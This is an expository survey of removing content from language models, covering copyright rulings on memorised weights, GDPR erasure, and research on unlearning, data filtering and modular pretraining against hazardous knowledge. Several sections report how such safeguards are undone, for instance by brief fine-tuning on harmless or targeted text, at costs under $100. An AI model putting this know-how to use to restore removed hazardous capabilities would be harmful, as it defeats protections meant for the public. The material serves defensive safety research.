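In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that a model's weights can be a copy of a work. US law defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. A disc containing a film qualifies, even though people need a player to watch it. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a text if someone can reconstruct a substantial portion of it from the model, exactly or nearly exactly, by any means and not only by ordinary prompting. Because training put the text there, they conclude that the model is already a copy before anyone prompts it.

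One example comes from the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Given the opening of a *Times* investigation into taxi loans, GPT-4 reproduced the next several paragraphs with only scattered changes. OpenAI replied that such prompting was adversarial and not typical use. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's argument by saying that a toothpick also contains the article, if you measure its length precisely enough and translate the digits into English.

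The comparison fails because the measuring instructions would have to contain the whole article. They would work equally well for an article not yet written, whereas a model continues memorised text far better than comparable text it wasn't trained on. Cooper and Grimmelmann similarly argue that a model, unlike a video recorder, is better at producing some outputs than others. They take no position on whether such copies infringe copyright, and a copy can be lawful, for instance as fair use.

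*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) addresses a difficulty with this argument: a model may produce the text on one attempt and not on the next. Copyright law has never had to address whether information that might or might not yield a work is a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. They find this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley discloses that he formerly represented defendants in some of the US cases, and Cooper co-wrote both papers. The functional approach is their prediction of how courts will rule, rather than a description of what the weights contain.

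Under the functional test, the same model could count as a copy of some books but not others. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost all of *1984* but very little of most other books, so it might be a copy of Orwell's novel and of few others.

The two approaches diverge most when a developer has suppressed a text without removing it:

- **An output filter** leaves the weights as they were. For Cooper and Grimmelmann the model is still a copy. Under the functional test, a company that keeps its model behind a good filter could argue that it is not, but the argument would fail once outsiders could download the weights and run them without the filter.
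- **Fine-tuning that makes recitation very improbable** changes the weights. If brief further training brings the text back, someone can still reconstruct it, so Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition probably still applies. The functional test would depend on how much effort counts as straightforward. A passage that takes 10<sup>15</sup> attempts to produce would be out of reach by prompting, but an hour of cheap fine-tuning might not be too much to ask.

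On the functional view, suppression can be a legal remedy, so the main thing to test is how durable it is. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) cautions against deciding legal questions directly from such tests. It argues that many extraction studies fail to distinguish memorisation, a technical property of a model, from copying, a legal conclusion.

### What courts have decided

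Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can count as a copy of a protected work. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 2025), a German music rights society sued over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. According to Scharrenberg and Sun, the Munich Regional Court held that memorising lyrics in the weights is an act of reproduction, even if the weights encode them only as probabilities. EU law allows copying for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns), but the court held that memorisation goes beyond the preparatory copying this exception covers. It held OpenAI responsible, not the users who typed the prompts, because OpenAI controlled the model's design and training data.

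The same court went further in July 2026 in a case against Suno, a company whose model generates music. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found infringement in the training, the memorisation, the offering of the model to the public and the outputs. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a copy. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages, and The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* adds that Suno may no longer produce outputs that closely imitate six songs. The order covers more than exact copies, so a method that only stopped exact repetition might not satisfy it.

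In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because the model did not store or reproduce them. Part of Getty's case also failed because the training had taken place outside the UK. The Freelance says the Suno ruling directly contradicts this one. The two courts' general statements do conflict, but their decisions can be reconciled. The Munich court reasoned in the Suno case that the model contained the songs because people could extract them. Under that test, a court could find that one model holds a copy of a famous song and that another holds no copy of an ordinary stock photograph. Getty has asked the Court of Appeal to overturn its defeat, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

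In a third ruling, on 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using the news agency ANI's articles while ANI's lawsuit continued. According to Srivastava's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*, Bansal held that storing the articles for training was fair dealing, an exception in India's Copyright Act, and that ChatGPT's answers were not substantially similar to them. He also found that ANI had failed to show any memorisation or regurgitation in ChatGPT's responses. The order is interim and does not establish what would follow if a publisher did prove memorisation. ANI has appealed. Its main argument, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026), is that the judge applied something like American fair use, which is broader than anything in Indian law.

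American courts have not yet decided whether weights can be a copy, according to Lemley and Cooper, although more than 100 lawsuits are pending. Two federal judges in California ruled in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, and one stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm. Courts have generally rejected the broader claim that a model infringes simply because it trained on a work. In September 2026, an appeals court upheld a finding that Ross Intelligence had infringed by training a legal research service on material from its competitor Westlaw, MediaPost reports in *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). The judges emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, Law360 notes in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

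The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first generative AI case, which the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, the court's adviser Maciej Szpunar recommends that it not answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He still discusses those questions, in part provisionally, and concludes that training involves acts of reproduction. The opinion does not bind the court, which has not yet ruled.

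His main concern is articles that the chatbot fetches from the web while it answers. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that under the opinion, facts remain free to use, but an answer that lets readers skip the article can breach the publisher's rights. Unlearning does not prevent this kind of copying, because a model can still retrieve and repeat an article that has been completely removed from its weights.

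### Requests to erase personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, so the wording of the information doesn't matter. If a model no longer recites a newspaper profile but still gives the home address printed in it, the newspaper may have little basis for a copyright complaint, but the model still discloses personal data about the person who lives there.

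Suppose that the newspaper wants its profile removed, and that the woman it describes wants her address removed. The likely outcomes differ at almost every level:

| What the treated model still does | Newspaper's copyright request | Woman's erasure request |
|---|---|---|
| Recites the profile without the address | Not met | Probably met |
| States the address in its own words | Probably met | Not met |
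| Gives the address only in another language or when shown her picture | Probably met | Not met |
| Retells the profile closely, without the address | Uncertain | Probably met |
| Describes someone else in the journalist's style | Probably met | Met |

NPO is prone to produce the result in the second row, where a treated model may no longer reproduce a sentence but can still paraphrase it. That might satisfy a copyright owner, but it would fail a person who had asked for the information to be erased, so a privacy test has to prompt the model for the fact in many forms.

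Even if the right to erasure reaches trained models, Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to read the law as requiring a company to delete a model at one person's request, since the model was also trained on data about thousands of others. They add that a request to delete training data may not concern the model's outputs. On that reading, untraining would be enough, even if the model had learned the same address from another website. If the request concerns the information itself, the developer must also deal with those other sources.

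In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and therefore outside the regulation. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them through queries, is insignificant, given all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. This test resembles Lemley and Cooper's functional test but is more demanding. A text that is awkward to extract might not count as a copy, but an address that a determined person could recover with reasonable effort would still be personal data. Suppression that fails after brief fine-tuning is therefore a weak answer to a privacy request, at least for a model that people can download.

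Replacing the information with something false is also a problem, because the regulation requires personal data to be accurate. If an edited model gives a wrong address for the woman, it could send strangers to someone else's home, so it is safer for the model to refuse to answer.

The right to erasure also has exceptions, for example where a legal obligation or certain kinds of research require keeping the data, or where erasure would conflict with freedom of expression. A private person's phone number is likely to qualify for removal and a politician's criminal conviction is not, although both are single facts about an individual and equally easy to put in a forget set.

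## Hazardous knowledge

Stopping a model from helping someone make a weapon is a different aim from removing a text or one person's data. A paraphrased explanation is as useful as the original, so removal has to reach the concepts and procedures behind the text. But ordinary science uses many of the same concepts and procedures, and removing them makes the model less useful for that work too.

### Objections to the argument

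A model's knowledge adds little danger if people can easily get it elsewhere. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make this point about models with search tools, since a person could use the same tools without the model. Li and colleagues worry that a model could also help by troubleshooting the steps where a project gets stuck.

Hazardous knowledge also has to be removed from the model itself. A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse and can screen its replies, but an unusual prompt may get past the refusals, and neither safeguard offers much protection once the weights are public. A model that lacks the knowledge can provide little hazardous information even when it answers the request.

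A genetic sequence or a piece of attack code may stop working if a few characters change, so preventing a model from reciting it exactly would remove part of the danger. Preventing exact recitation of explanations would remove very little, because a model can still paraphrase them.

Removal may not have to cover a whole subject, though. On one view, a few rare details account for most of the danger, because the general science is in textbooks and a project fails if one essential detail is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps and someone with a model's help gets each right with probability 0.9. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. If the model loses one crucial detail and the chance of getting that step right falls to 0.05, the chance of completing the project falls to about 0.02. Removing that detail would give much of the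 protection of removing the whole field, and the model would lose almost no ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues offer some support for this view, since they suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a small subset of the training documents.

Such a removal would also be fragile because, by the same arithmetic, one good search result would raise the chance from 0.02 back to 0.35. The developer would need to know which details matter and which others could replace them, and a forget set that listed them would itself be dangerous. For this reason, Li and colleagues chose not to build a dataset of sensitive information.

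Removing hazardous knowledge is likely to make a model less useful for ordinary science, because the two overlap. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that knowledge used to make vaccines overlaps with knowledge used to develop biological weapons. The size of the loss varies a good deal between experiments, so it has to be measured. Li and colleagues say removing knowledge of cybersecurity may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving the public a model without the knowledge and giving approved researchers the original, which would limit who is affected.

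### What WMDP measures

Most tests of dangerous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built at a cost of more than $200,000. It has roughly 4,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions by working out how an attacker might proceed and what knowledge that would require. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

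The questions do not ask for the most dangerous knowledge directly. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. General science should stay in the model, and instructions for a weapon should not be in a public test. WMDP covers the level in between, using three kinds of substitute for the most sensitive material:

- Precursors are things a person would have to know first. Research on making viruses more transmissible, for example, comes before designing a new one.
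- Neighbours are topics close to the sensitive ones, near the boundary of what is safe to publish.
- Components are parts of a larger whole, such as the separate parts of a cyberweapon. The authors favoured components that are mainly useful for attack.

Li and colleagues hope that a model that loses the middle level will lose the top level too. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They don't conclude from a high score that a model could help, because it might know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

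Multiple-choice questions also let a model score well above chance without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had about the same accuracy after RMU in the comparison with ELM, so its score cannot show how much biology it still knew. O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

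Even the stricter versions test only recall of facts, not laboratory skill, the reading of images or the use of software tools, all of which may matter for a real project. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that work as agents, criticises a more general assumption behind unlearning methods, that question-and-answer tests are enough to reveal what knowledge a model retains.

### Training the knowledge back in

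A low score after unlearning may mean only that the model has stopped giving the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the information if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the original weights would have been slightly different, but the treated weights should show no predictable difference.

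Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They took sets of facts that do not imply one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Retraining on some facts could not teach the model the others, so any improvement on the rest had to come from information still in the weights.

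They did this with Llama 3 8B and three methods: GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. They considered only versions that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 per cent. For facts from the original training, retraining recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy the model would have had without unlearning. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing also produces some correct answers. If accuracy without unlearning were 65 per cent on four-option questions, recovering 88 per cent of it would mean 57 per cent. Relative to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, the model would have regained about 80 per cent of what it had known, which still means that unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

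Deeb and Roger also warn that tests like TOFU, which use facts learned in a later fine-tuning stage, may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments and likewise report that retraining usually restored the removed content immediately. They suggest that ordinary unlearning deactivates the relevant parts of a model, and that gradient descent cannot erase inactive parts. To reactivate those parts, they repeatedly train a copy of the model on the unwanted material, and they use this copy to work out which weights to change. They change a weight only if the change would help the model on retained text.

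This held up 40 per cent better than TAR, an earlier method designed to resist retraining. But the largest model tested had one billion weights. The researchers also did not run Deeb and Roger's test, although they say it could settle whether the capability is gone.

Retraining a model on harmless text can be enough to restore dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid it. A company that downloaded such a model and adapted it for harmless work could restore the knowledge by accident.

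### Knowledge and behaviour need different objectives

Developers may also want to remove harmful behaviour, such as writing abuse. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* tested whether one objective can remove both dangerous knowledge and harmful behaviour in four models with seven to eight billion weights. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers used a variant of RMU that uses only the direction of the activations, not their length. This variant reduced toxic language by only 2 to 3 per cent.

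They then designed an objective for toxicity. They trained a linear classifier at each of nine layers to recognise toxic text, which gave a direction *d<sub>i</sub>* for each layer *i*. The new forget loss is

$$L_{\text{toxic}} = \text{average of } \sum_{i} \left( h_i(x) \cdot d_i \right)^2$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the activation at the last token of a toxic text *x*. The loss is zero when the activations are at right angles to the toxic direction in all nine layers. This reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 per cent. One reason for using several layers is that the toxic direction changes from layer to layer, so an objective that acts on a single layer misses much of it.

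The knowledge objective was also unreliable. On a combined score for forgetting and general ability, it beat the other methods on three of the models but scored zero on Llama-3.1-8B, almost certainly because the model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar difference for data filtering, in which developers leave material out of the training data. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, so leaving out examples of abuse does not prevent abusive replies. Scientific facts are precise, which makes them better candidates for filtering.

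### Filtering whole documents

Filtering the training data avoids having to erase knowledge from a trained model, but the developer still has to decide how much text to remove along with each dangerous passage. The simplest option is to remove the whole document. O'Brien and colleagues first searched the training data for a list of terms that a language model had extracted from the WMDP biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 per cent of the total, went straight into the training set. The researchers then used a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

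The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training set. On the version of WMDP with hidden options, the filtered models scored no better than chance. With the options visible, they scored above chance, and circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores than filtering.

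The clearest advantage of filtering was its resistance to retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology papers of the kind they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles restored none of the filtered knowledge.

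Running even 10,000 steps costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable text could reverse the filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is no real obstacle, but expect the text to be harder to obtain. They cite the cost of producing WMDP, including its collection of papers. Truly dangerous material should be even harder to assemble, although they do not know how much of it an attacker would need.

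They saw no overall loss of ability outside biology. But the filter removed many harmless documents, because a paper can mention pathogens without containing anything dangerous.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information by having a model rewrite the biology papers with errors. They mixed these false papers into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology made the models better at spotting plausible answers.

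### Filtering single tokens

A web page about farming may contain one sentence on disease, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the page. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject to keep.

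The researchers labeled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into interpretable features. They marked tokens that strongly activated medical features, along with nearby tokens, so that a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" would count as medical. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the full training set. One version of the method kept the medical tokens in the model's input but never trained the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a blank marker.

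Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They calculated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which was trained with tokens blanked out, using less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. Matching their largest document-filtered model would take about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions.

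Token filtering damaged biology knowledge less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest token-filtered models were slightly worse at biology questions and no worse at other sciences. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After brief training, the model whose training text had blanked-out tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

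Retraining could still bring the largest models back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text. This took 13 times as many tokens after blanking as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. The two studies differ in model size, subject, the safeguard used for comparison and the measure of recovery, so the benefit of document filtering over unlearning remains uncertain.

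The method also needs good labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Removing tokens more aggressively can make up for a poor classifier, but the model then loses more of what it should keep.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Labelling errors matter less if the model itself helps to sort the material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, keep the unwanted text in the training data but reserve a small part of the model for it. They treat three kinds of text differently:

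- Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole model, but only the reserved weights change.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains everything in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Boglioni and colleagues used a similar technique to give invented facts a known location, but the aim here is to create one that can be deleted.

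The arrangement helps with unwanted text that nobody has labelled. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, they respond most strongly to new text on that subject and absorb most of what the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

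For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 units in each feed-forward block for that knowledge. They compared this method with a weak filter, which dropped only articles classed as biology, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Relearning biology took 350 fine-tuning steps after the reserved weights were deleted, 350 after strict filtering, 325 after weak filtering and 50 after RMU.

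The model retained more of the neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered model and less than the weakly filtered one, but it retained less biology than either. On general knowledge, it performed as if it had received 5 to 6 per cent less training. That may explain part of its resistance, since a generally weaker model has more to learn. Both models were tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text.

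Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects and to models of up to five billion weights. In their main experiment, they added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run replaces five models trained on differently filtered data. A hospital could use the virology module while the public version runs without it. Removing modules closely matched data filtering at every model size and withstood retraining better than unlearning did.

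*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to do this with a model that has already been trained. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. It moves hazardous knowledge into extra sub-networks that the developer can then remove.

### Suppressing a subject during training

Filtering does not teach the model how to handle the missing subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also uses the removed documents in training. Glarou and Jaggi again chose to remove medicine, and filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the training tokens. While training on the rest, every 50 steps they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

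The table shows results for models with about one billion weights. The two loss columns show how much worse each model did than an unfiltered one before any retraining, measured by the probability it gave to correct answers. The last column shows how many tokens of medical text it took to retrain each model to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Rise in loss, medical questions | Rise in loss, biology questions | Tokens needed to recover |
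|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression made the attacker retrain on about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone did, with little further harm to biology performance. The advantage was smaller in smaller models, falling to three times as many tokens in the smallest. RMU did the most damage to the medical answers before retraining but added very little resistance to it, which is another reason not to judge removal by a test taken at that stage.

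Gradient ascent tends to ruin a model that has already been trained, but it gave the best balance of the seven objectives that Glarou and Jaggi tried. They suggest that it works here because ordinary training continues between the steps and maintains the model's other abilities. Training software keeps running averages of past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi used separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. In a small model, sharing the averages raised the loss on biology text by 25.60, compared with 0.57 when they were separate.

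Two million tokens is still only about 0.01 per cent of what the largest model saw in training, and every model recovered within the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran. The advantage also looked smaller on medical questions than on medical text, and by the end of the attack the suppressed model answered them about as badly as the token-filtered one. The researchers trained each model only once and tested only one subject, so the growth with size may not continue in much larger models or hold for truly hazardous knowledge.

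### Filtering protein models

Specialised biology models test O'Brien and colleagues' hope that a shortage of text will hold attackers back. A protein language model learns to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model learns to predict words. Developers usually release the weights, and some have left viral sequences out of the training data as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins.

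Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral sequences but hardly changed their performance on other sequences. In the largest model, it also weakened predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins. One family of viruses accounted for most of the damage, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on other families. Still, this is the clearest evidence that removal doesn't always harm neighbouring knowledge. These models apparently learn little about other proteins from viral ones.

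Fine-tuning on the missing sequences undid the safeguard. It restored nearly all of the lost performance and, for the largest model, took $47 to $79 of computing time. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, whereas suitable text for fine-tuning a language model may be hard to collect. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data.

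The compute needed for recovery rose with model size, from below 5 exaFLOPs (5 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations) for a model with 650 million weights to between 14 and 24 for one with 3 billion. The amount of data needed also rose as a share of the original training data, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as their language models grew. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, but Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which could explain some of the difference.

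### Knowledge from the prompt, from search and from general science

All of these methods act on what a model learns in training, so none of them stops it from using what it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert would find easy with a particular paper's abstract and hard without it. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. This is to be expected, because the filter was meant to preserve the general skill of reading a passage and answering questions about it. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

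Unlike filtering, circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts. Combining the two methods also helped against several other attacks. But when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked.

A company that keeps its weights private can make use of the gap. It could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted researchers. If the weights are public, anyone can supply the papers.

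A model might also infer what was left out from the rest of its training data, as GPT-3.5 did with the unnamed cities. Filters are poorly suited to preventing this because they select text by subject. Rathi and Radford point out that some tokens may improve a dangerous ability without containing any dangerous knowledge, and a classifier would be unlikely to flag them.

The protein experiments give mixed evidence on whether models can make up for filtered data. When Maiwald and colleagues left only some families of viruses out of the training data, the damage was largely confined to those families, so the models could not compensate by learning from related viruses. But fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter permits, also improved its predictions about mutations in viral proteins. This closed 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered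 model on one set of tests and 33 per cent on another. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still performed better.

No one knows how much of the missing knowledge a large language model could reconstruct. The filtered language models in these studies had at most 6.9 billion weights, and none was a strong reasoner. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow, but they allow that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through. A developer who also wanted to stop a model from deriving the knowledge would have to start removing the general biology and chemistry that filtering was supposed to spare.
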